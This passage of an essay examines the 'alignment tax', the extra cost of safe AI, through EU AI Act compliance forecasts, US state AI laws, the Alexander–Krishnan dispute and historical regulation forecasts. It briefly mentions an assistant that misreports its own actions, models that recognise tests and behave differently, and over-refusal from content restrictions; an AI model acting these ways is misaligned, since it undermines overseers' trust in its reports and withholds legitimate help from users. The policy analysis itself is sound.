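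A much larger tax may be acceptable where nobody competes for customers. Leike gives the example of a developer that uses AI to do alignment research. Suppose an unaligned system could do the research with computation worth 1 percent of the cost of the next model. An aligned system with a 1,000 percent tax would need eleven times as much, or 11 percent of the cost of the model, which is expensive but affordable. The calculation fails if each generation of models has a much higher tax than the last, because the taxes compound.

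### Safety work that improves the product

Alignment can also make a model more useful, in which case the tax is negative. Language models trained only to predict text are hard to use because they aren't trained to help. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. On average, people who compared answers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted with examples of the task. A model less than a hundredth of the size needs far less computation per answer, so for these customers the saving was much larger than the losses on translation and question-answering tests.

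*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that researchers will probably find more techniques like this, invented for safety but so helpful to other abilities that even a company interested only in profit has to adopt them. That is a prediction, though InstructGPT makes it plausible. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults also suggest that some alignment work pays for itself, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own actions.

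The same essay accepts that other safety approaches need not have a negative tax. Leike likewise points out that the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Whether a measure has a negative tax probably depends on who benefits from it. Training a model to follow instructions helps the customer who gives them. Anthropic's classifiers and Moonshot's removal of hacking data mainly protect other people from what a customer might do, as pollution controls protect a factory's neighbors. Most customers would therefore have little reason to pay extra for these measures.

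## Forecasts of what AI safety rules will cost

Governments can require safeguards that customers would not pay for, and some AI rules of this kind already exist. Forecasts of what these rules will cost differ more than the early forecasts for airbags did. One published forecast for the European Union's AI Act is about 13 times as high as another based on the same data.

### The EU AI Act: €31 billion or €2.4 billion

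The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those schools use to assess students or decide whom to admit. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated for the Commission what firms would spend to comply.

Renda and colleagues imagined a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks a firm would have to do to meet five requirements, which cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Using standard time estimates from the German statistical office, they calculated that the tasks would take about 343 hours and cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an extra employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for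 data. The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the cost of developing the system.

Later that year, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, published a much more alarming figure in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller said he had started from the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS, the research institute that led the 2021 study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably multiplied the 17 percent by all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The study's figures support this explanation. The table shows how the five-year total changes with two assumptions. Every total uses the study's higher forecast of AI investment.

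| Share of AI systems covered | Total cost | Total cost after deducting work firms would do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Mueller's figure is at the top left, and the figure CEPS defends is at the bottom right. Most of the gap comes from the share of AI systems covered. Mueller told Tech Monitor that sectors making up as much as 35 percent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. Even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, the total would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of the headline figure. The Act also covers only particular uses within a sector, as CEPS points out, so a school's timetable software would not be high-risk just because it is used in education.

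But the 10 percent is also an assumption. Renda and colleagues write that the share is unknown, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent, which would put the total between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, found the definition of high-risk systems too broad for the 10 percent to be credible and asked for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, objected that the proposal also defined AI so broadly that it would regulate much ordinary software.

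The deduction for work that firms would do anyway makes less difference to the total, but it is harder to justify. Renda and colleagues assumed that IT firms already did half of the required work and that firms in less data-intensive sectors did less. They expected every other sector to narrow the gap by 2025. Only a few, such as finance, would close or nearly close it, and manufacturing, construction and real estate would get only about halfway to the IT level. The deduction therefore grows from 9 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025. Some of that growth comes from firms learning to comply with the Act. This learning lowers the cost of compliance, but firms would not have done it without the Act, so it doesn't belong in the baseline.

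Mueller argued that the Act was unnecessary if firms already made their systems accurate and robust. A Commission official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not be left to companies' good will. Some firms probably take this care already and others don't, in which case the Act costs the careful firms little and still forces the rest to change.

### What the lower forecast leaves out

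Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice and consultants from their estimate. Most experts at one of their workshops also thought the estimate's wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, compliance would cost about €40,000 per system, or 24 percent of the system's cost.

The €2.4 billion also excludes certification. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system. Their forecast implies about 107,000 high-risk systems over the five years, so the total would roughly double if all of them needed an examination. Qualified examiners were also extremely scarce, which could make the first years more expensive. The European Commission nevertheless used lower figures in its official cost table, which listed €6,000 to €7,000 per application for initial compliance and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs.

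Small firms might pay far more per product. Mueller wrote that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could spend up to €400,000 on compliance for a single high-risk product, about 40 percent of its profits. CEPS thinks he added together two figures from the study, €330,000 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures that an auditor checks) and €71,400 to maintain it for a year. Both figures were based on an expert's description of a medical device company with 100 employees.

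Commission staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that counting the cost of a quality management system would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is doubtful for software companies, since Renda and colleagues report that many had to certify such a system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. A software start-up could therefore face a bill as large as the one Mueller describes, although the final Act allows small firms a simpler system.

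Both sides counted only what firms spend. Analysts for the UK government noted that this leaves out effects on prices, small firms and consumers' trust. In their model, greater trust in AI could offset much of the cost of regulation, but they call this result indicative because they had little data.

### A forecast period that ended before the rules began

Renda and colleagues assumed that the Act would take effect in 2022. It entered into force in August 2024, and the high-risk requirements were to follow in 2026 and 2027, so firms' only spending on those requirements from 2021 to 2025 was on preparation. Both forecasts were far too high for those years, but that doesn't show whether €29,277 per system was a good estimate.

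The Act has also changed since the 2021 forecast. It now includes obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which the estimate of five requirements did not cover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states approved a version of them in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The requirements now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to a Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). The report still puts the yearly cost at about €29,300 per system.

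The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates that its amendments to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Many of the estimates build on the original assessment of the Act, so they may repeat its errors. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital measures, including the AI Act amendments.

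Critics disagree about how much the amendments change. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the proposed changes substantive and the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. That time may help limit compliance costs, which the Commission warned could rise significantly because technical standards and certification bodies were not ready. But firms that had already prepared for the 2026 deadline cannot recover what they spent.

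Old forecasts can also be cited as if they were measured costs. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade association DigitalEurope estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is also Renda and colleagues' upper forecast for the whole world in 2025, while their forecast for the EU was €726 million. If DigitalEurope used the global forecast, it overstated the European cost more than fourfold. Its members also report that their compliance costs have risen by 13 percent in six years. This is closer to an observed cost, but it covers all regulation, so we cannot tell how much the AI Act contributed.

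### Alexander's 1 to 2 percent

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of general-purpose models. As the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes them, they require these companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Alexander estimated the cost in a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

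Alexander began with two nonprofits that already did similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Because companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for a company's testing. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested ten times that figure, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside safety audits and chips that report their location.

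He calculates that if the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large. He considers export controls on chips far more important, because the American advantage in computing power could range from thirtyfold to less than twofold depending on these controls.

The percentage depends heavily on the training budget. For a developer that spends $1 billion on training, the same $25 million would be 2.5 percent, and the tenfold allowance would raise it to 25 percent. Smaller firms may also struggle with paperwork that a large developer would hardly notice. From the New World cites an estimate by Rinehart that a single federal reporting rule could require up to 1,140 hours per business, or about 28 forty-hour weeks.

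Alexander doesn't apply his estimate of 1 to 2 percent to rules for the users of AI. Colorado's 2024 law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess its effects every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks such duties could discourage many small organizations from using AI at all. The EU's high-risk requirements resemble Colorado's law more than California's, so his estimate doesn't contradict the EU study's 17 percent.

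### Krishnan's objection

The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company cannot keep safety work separate from everything else it does. Researchers try fewer ideas when more people have to coordinate before anything can happen. Talented young engineers may also avoid a company with a lot of compliance work. States add legal uncertainty because companies have to interpret their very different laws on matters ranging from discrimination to deepfakes.

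Krishnan's main example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He argues that the department burdens the business far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff suggests. He may be right, but headcount doesn't measure how much a department slows a company down. Much of a legal department's work has nothing to do with safety rules, and Krishnan acknowledges that the lawyers also prevent losses.

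In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander objected that Krishnan was counting friction twice, because the tenfold increase already included complexity and delay. Krishnan was willing to accept 1 to 2 percent as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he sees friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, which more money may not remove.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, a 2 percent increase in the cost of training shortens it by three to six days (log₁₀ 1.02 ≈ 0.0086, multiplied by 365 or 730 days). A rule that delayed development by two weeks would shorten the lead by more than that, even if complying were free.

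Required tests do little to slow development if researchers can keep working on the next model while others finish the testing, though the company still loses sales. But if the researchers need the finished model to build the next one, delays can add up from one generation to the next. Krishnan thinks speed matters most if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

Another reader commented that leading developers already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, these laws add little cost for most of them and mainly stop developers from abandoning the work later.

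### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Alexander and Krishnan roughly agree about testing budgets, so deciding between them requires data on how long the rules delay development. Developers would have to record when each model finished training, when each required test ended, and when the model was released. They would also have to say which tests they would have run without the law, and whether work on the next model stopped in the meantime. Researchers could then compare schedules before and after a law took effect. If required steps delay development by only a few days, Alexander's estimate is about right. If the delays are longer and grow with each generation of models, Krishnan's objection is stronger.

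A control group would be hard to find, because the laws cover the leading American developers, and Chinese companies differ from them in access to chips. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause training and drop a model are not clear evidence of what the laws cost either, because the company says it was applying its own requirements.

Government orders can also impose costs that estimates based on staff, testing and computation leave out. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic could not sell the models for 19 days, and customers who relied on them presumably had to find substitutes. The order did not enforce SB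 53 or the RAISE Act, so its costs are not costs of those laws. But it supports Krishnan's point about legal uncertainty, because a developer cannot easily budget for such an order.

### Using AI to comply

Renda and colleagues based their cost estimate on people doing the paperwork, the familiar method in 2021, much as other forecasters had assumed conventional pollution controls. AI may make some of this work cheaper. *A Business-Centric Approach to Cutting Red Tape* (2025), a study commissioned by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, included work on AI models that extract compliance obligations from legal texts.

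Based on the 2021 figures, if AI did all 343 hours of administrative work for free, the cost per system would fall by 37 percent, from €29,277 to €18,300. Most of the remaining cost is for extra staff and security testing. AI could do some of that work too, but a firm still needs people for human oversight. Certification may be harder for a firm to automate, because €18,200 of the estimated €23,000 goes to outside examiners, who charge €300 to €400 an hour.

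## How far past forecasting errors apply to the alignment tax

People who expect AI safety rules to be affordable often point to older industries. *Regulation Works* (2026) describes how carmakers and drug companies resisted safety rules and then found compliance cheaper than they had predicted. It concludes that anyone who now wants to leave AI to the market should have to explain why this time is different. The reasoning has three steps:

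1. Forecasts of what mandates will cost have tended to be too high.
2. An estimate of the alignment tax is a forecast of the same kind.
3. Anyone who uses such an estimate should therefore lower it.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes a similar argument based on solar power. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. AE Studio expects early investment to make alignment cheaper in the same way.

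Krishnan draws the opposite lesson from the history of regulation. In Strange Loop Canon, he cites financial rules after 2008, aviation rules after the September 11 attacks, and US drug regulation as cases where sensible first rules created an apparatus that then expanded. Both sides have real examples, so which lesson applies to the alignment tax depends on how closely it resembles the costs that people forecast in the past.

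### Whose forecasts were too high

The first step holds more for a rule's opponents than for regulators. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) gives the example of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Industry first estimated that they would add $860 to the cost of a car, while a 1972 report by the National Academy of Sciences put the figure at $288. The threefold gap shows how much a forecast can depend on who makes it, but because both figures are forecasts, it doesn't show how far either was from the actual cost.

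Regulators' forecasts give less support for lowering an alignment tax estimate. Regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, but an alignment tax of 20 percent is a unit cost, the extra cost of one aligned system. EPA and OSHA underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them.

Some opponents warn about effects other than cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI warned that companies would leave the state. In a statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the bill's sponsor replied that the technology industry had said the same about California's data privacy law, and that it had not happened. That precedent is a good reason to doubt the warning, but companies can stay and still pay a lot to comply. *Automated Compliance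 and the Regulation of AI* cites a state estimate of about $55 billion for initial compliance with the privacy law.

Opponents also misdescribed SB 1047. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists false claims about how confident developers had to be that a model was safe and which models they had to be able to shut down. If a forecast includes the cost of a duty that isn't in the bill, removing that cost is better than dividing the whole forecast by a historical average.

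### Correcting a 20 percent tax

Suppose someone forecasts that an aligned system will cost 20 percent more than an unaligned one. The table shows 20 percent divided by the ratio of forecast cost to later cost for each of several groups of rules and projects.

| Where the ratio comes from | Forecast ÷ later cost | The 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules in the Dutch environmental plan | 1.13 | 18% |
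| Hodges's 12 rules, most of which had higher ratios | 2 | 10% |
| Five OSHA rules in Simpson's data | About 4 | 5% |
| Three British rules in Simpson's data | 0.37 | 54% |
| US nuclear plants begun after 1970 | 0.293 | 68% |

Neither 2 nor 1.13 applies directly to AI as a divisor for cost forecasts, though someone who expects a low alignment tax could choose 2 and someone more cautious could choose 1.13. The Dutch figure compares total costs, in a country with unusually good statistics. The divisor of 2 comes from a list on which every forecast was too high, and several of the forecasts came from famous disputes. The nuclear figure covers whole power plants, not only their safety features. To choose among these ratios, we would need to know how past forecasts of the alignment tax turned out, and hardly anyone has checked.

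Even errors from the right group of rules might not justify correcting a forecast. If costs are skewed, as Simpson suspects, most forecasts can be too high even if they are right on average. In the example with three rules that cost $60 million and one that costs $220 million, an agency could lower its forecast for each rule from $100 million to $60 million. It would then be right three times out of four, but its total would be $160 million too low. A developer who lowers an alignment tax estimate for the same reason will usually be closer to the truth, but will be badly unprepared for a model that is very hard to align.

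### Who estimates the alignment tax

A developer that opposes a rule has a reason to estimate a high tax, as carmakers did with airbags. But many published estimates come from people with a reason to estimate a low one. Researchers who propose a new safety method want to show that it barely reduces a model's abilities, and a company that advertises its safeguards wants customers to think the tax is small. Supporters of a law want it to look affordable.

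*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for AI Policy, argued for mandatory testing. Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million Google spent training its Gemini model. Wilson expected this percentage to fall as training became more expensive.

Alexander's allowance of $25 million, about a year later, was more than 100 times Wilson's estimate, but the training budget was also far larger, so the share was again about 0.1 percent. The two estimates cover different work, since Wilson priced one set of tests and Alexander a yearly budget. But they suggest that spending on tests may grow along with spending on training, in which case the percentage would not fall as Wilson expected. Neither estimate looks like an opponent's exaggeration, so there is little reason to lower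 them further.

Critics of regulation think that official estimates are too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports an experiment in which language models acted as compliance officers. For a California rule on risk assessments, two of the models projected 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. These projections are also forecasts, and nobody has compared them with what companies actually spent, so they show only that people can dispute an AI cost estimate as too low as well as too high.

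### Methods that may stop working

Airbags worked before the government required them. GM had sold thousands of cars with airbags in the 1970s, and engineers could use crash tests to check how well a cheaper design protected people. With catalytic converters, the dispute was about price and timing. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, GM and Ford sued to delay the 1975 deadline, but carmakers never doubted that converters could reduce emissions.

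Nobody knows whether the methods that align today's AI models will work on much more capable ones. The AE Studio essay argues that alignment is, on balance, not a cost, but concedes in a footnote that the methods it praises are highly unlikely to be sufficient for superintelligent systems. Its comparison with solar power is weakest for the systems that worry people most, because solar panels already produced electricity when they cost $100 per watt and engineers only had to make them cheaper.

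In a post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) says it could put its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place at "reasonable costs". It warns that this may not remain true for more capable models, and that some stronger safeguards may be impossible for one company alone. As an example, it cites a RAND report on preventing theft of a model's parameters. RAND considers it "currently not possible" to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable hackers.

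If nobody has an alignment method that works, there is no estimate of the alignment tax to correct. In that case, rules that depended on technology that had not yet been invented, such as those on vinyl chloride and coke ovens, are a better comparison than the airbag rules, and that technology was not always developed.

It is also harder to test whether an AI system is safe. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a longer laboratory study, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model can also sometimes recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

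Poor tests could make the alignment tax look smaller than it is. A developer could think a cheap method had aligned a model when it had only improved the model's behavior in tests. OSHA's coke oven rule also looked cheap, largely because steel companies had not fully complied. Nobody can measure whether an AI system is aligned as reliably as inspectors can measure the air around a coke oven.

### Paying again for each model

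Every car needs its own airbag, but a developer can align a model once and copy it at almost no cost. If aligning the model costs $50 million, that is $5 per user with 10 million users and 5 cents per user with a billion.

The saving is smaller for safeguards that require computation every time someone uses the model. In a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a reader objects that these running costs are always positive, even if safety training improves the model. Developers also replace their models often, so they spread the cost of aligning each one over less time. They can reuse data and code, as OpenAI did after InstructGPT, but they have to test every new model and may need new methods for it.

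Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, distinguishes problems that can be solved once from problems that keep returning. Error-correcting codes largely solved the problem of messages getting garbled in transmission, and using them adds little overhead. Computer security needs constant work because new systems give attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller ongoing one.

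The total cost of safeguards can rise even as each one gets cheaper. Suppose a new safeguard adds 10 percent to the cost of running a model, and this added cost halves with each new model. If a developer adds one safeguard per model, the total added cost is 10 percent for the first model, 15 percent for the second and 17.5 percent for the third, and it approaches 20 percent. Anthropic's classifiers have become much cheaper, but they cover only a few kinds of weapons.

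Krishnan expects legal requirements to accumulate in this way. Alexander had argued in Astral Codex Ten that small rules now could prevent larger ones later, because governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe. Both effects are plausible, and a forecast for a single rule would miss both.

A developer may not need its most expensive safeguards for every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly but very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If 1 percent of tasks cost eleven times as much as before, the average cost per task would rise by only 10 percent. But the developer would have to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance, and missing one could be disastrous.

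### Whether the tax falls as AI improves

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of which part of the tax should shrink as models grow. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each skill correspond to directions in this space. The tax rate for a skill is cos²α, where α is the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The rate is 0 if the directions are at right angles, because training can then change one without affecting the other, and 1 if they lie along the same line.

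Some directions overlap only because the model has to fit many features into a limited space. For m skills unrelated to safety in d dimensions, this part of the tax rate is roughly m/d. With 400 such skills, it would be 0.1 in 4,000 dimensions and 0.05 in 8,000, but it stops shrinking if the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions. Other skills overlap with safety because of how the two are related in the data, and that part of the tax rate remains however large the model gets.

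Young suggests measuring the tax on each task in models of different sizes. If the tax on a task keeps falling as models grow, larger models may solve the problem, but if it levels off above zero, developers face a lasting trade-off. Such measurements would be better evidence about AI than any ratio from car or pollution rules.

However, Young's rate does not measure the percentage of performance a model loses. At a rate of 0.2, a developer could achieve about 89 percent of the largest possible safety gain without any loss of skill (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). And because the rate is a squared cosine, it is the same whether making a model safer weakens a skill or strengthens it.

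AI may also lower the cost of safety work by doing more of it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that forecasts of compliance costs will be too high if they ignore this. It cites the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, whose expected cost fell as renewable energy became cheaper. That example is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect. But the general point is sound, and the paper proposes laws that would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. It acknowledges that this could be too late if AI develops dangerous abilities first.

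AI can also speed up the research that makes models more powerful. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, notes that most technologies don't affect their own development this way. Better solar panels, for example, do little to help people do research. Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capabilities. If AI automates work on capabilities sooner than work on safety, the tax needed to keep AI safe rises. This could easily happen, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

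Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time AI is far more capable, researchers will probably have worked out how to keep the tax low. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this, but if it is right, even an accurate measurement of today's tax would greatly underestimate the tax in the years that matter most.

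### Costs that the old studies did not count

Some critics of AI regulation worry more about lost innovation than about what companies will spend. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, describes the long-run cost of AI regulation as the "projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* uses the history of car safety to argue against regulation. It blames bad-faith arguments for the failure of two 2017 bills that would have created national rules for driverless cars, and argues that public safety suffered.

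We can't answer this objection by pointing to the record of high forecasts, because most of the studies compared forecast and actual spending and left out lost innovation, which nobody could measure. But the omission doesn't show that such losses are large. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that Europe's data protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. That law applied to small app developers as well as large companies, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only the largest AI developers, so similar losses are less likely.

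### When every developer has to pay

A rule can change what a safeguard costs a developer even if the engineering cost stays the same. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and a safeguard makes a model 20 percent worse. If only one company uses it, its customers can switch to a model that is 25 percent better. If both have to use it, customers still bear the alignment tax because both models are 20 percent worse, but the safeguard gives them no reason to switch companies.

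*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a formal model of this kind of competition. Each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it compete, and safety, which affects the probability of a disaster. A developer that spends more on safety bears the whole competitive loss, while everyone benefits from the lower risk.

Anthropic used a similar argument when it revised its policy in February 2026. It had earlier committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified the change mainly by arguing that the level of risk depends on what all leading developers do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy as saying that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections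 would set the pace". The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue development, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* is more optimistic about voluntary safeguards. It argues that developers can bear small taxes because a few cautious technology companies would dominate the market and soon stop racing. The race has continued, though this was a reasonable guess when Microsoft had only just added GPT-4 to its search engine. The essay also argues that governments can and should mandate alignment taxes, as they do safety costs in other industries. It cites nuclear power as an industry where regulation can completely throttle progress. US nuclear plants all had to follow the same safety rules, but they still had to compete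 with coal and gas.

The comparable competition in AI comes from developers in other countries. US airbag rules applied to every new car sold in the country, including imports. SB 1047 would likewise have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. But a foreign developer could still sell an unregulated model elsewhere, or use it for research in its own country.

This matters most for delay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a rule that forbids developers to distribute their most advanced models for six months. Better technology can make the required paperwork cheaper, but it can't shorten the six months. If the United States leads China by one to two years, as Alexander estimates, a six-month wait that applied only to American models would cut that lead by a quarter to a half for released models. Pause AI, a group that wants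 to halt development of more advanced AI, therefore asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign.
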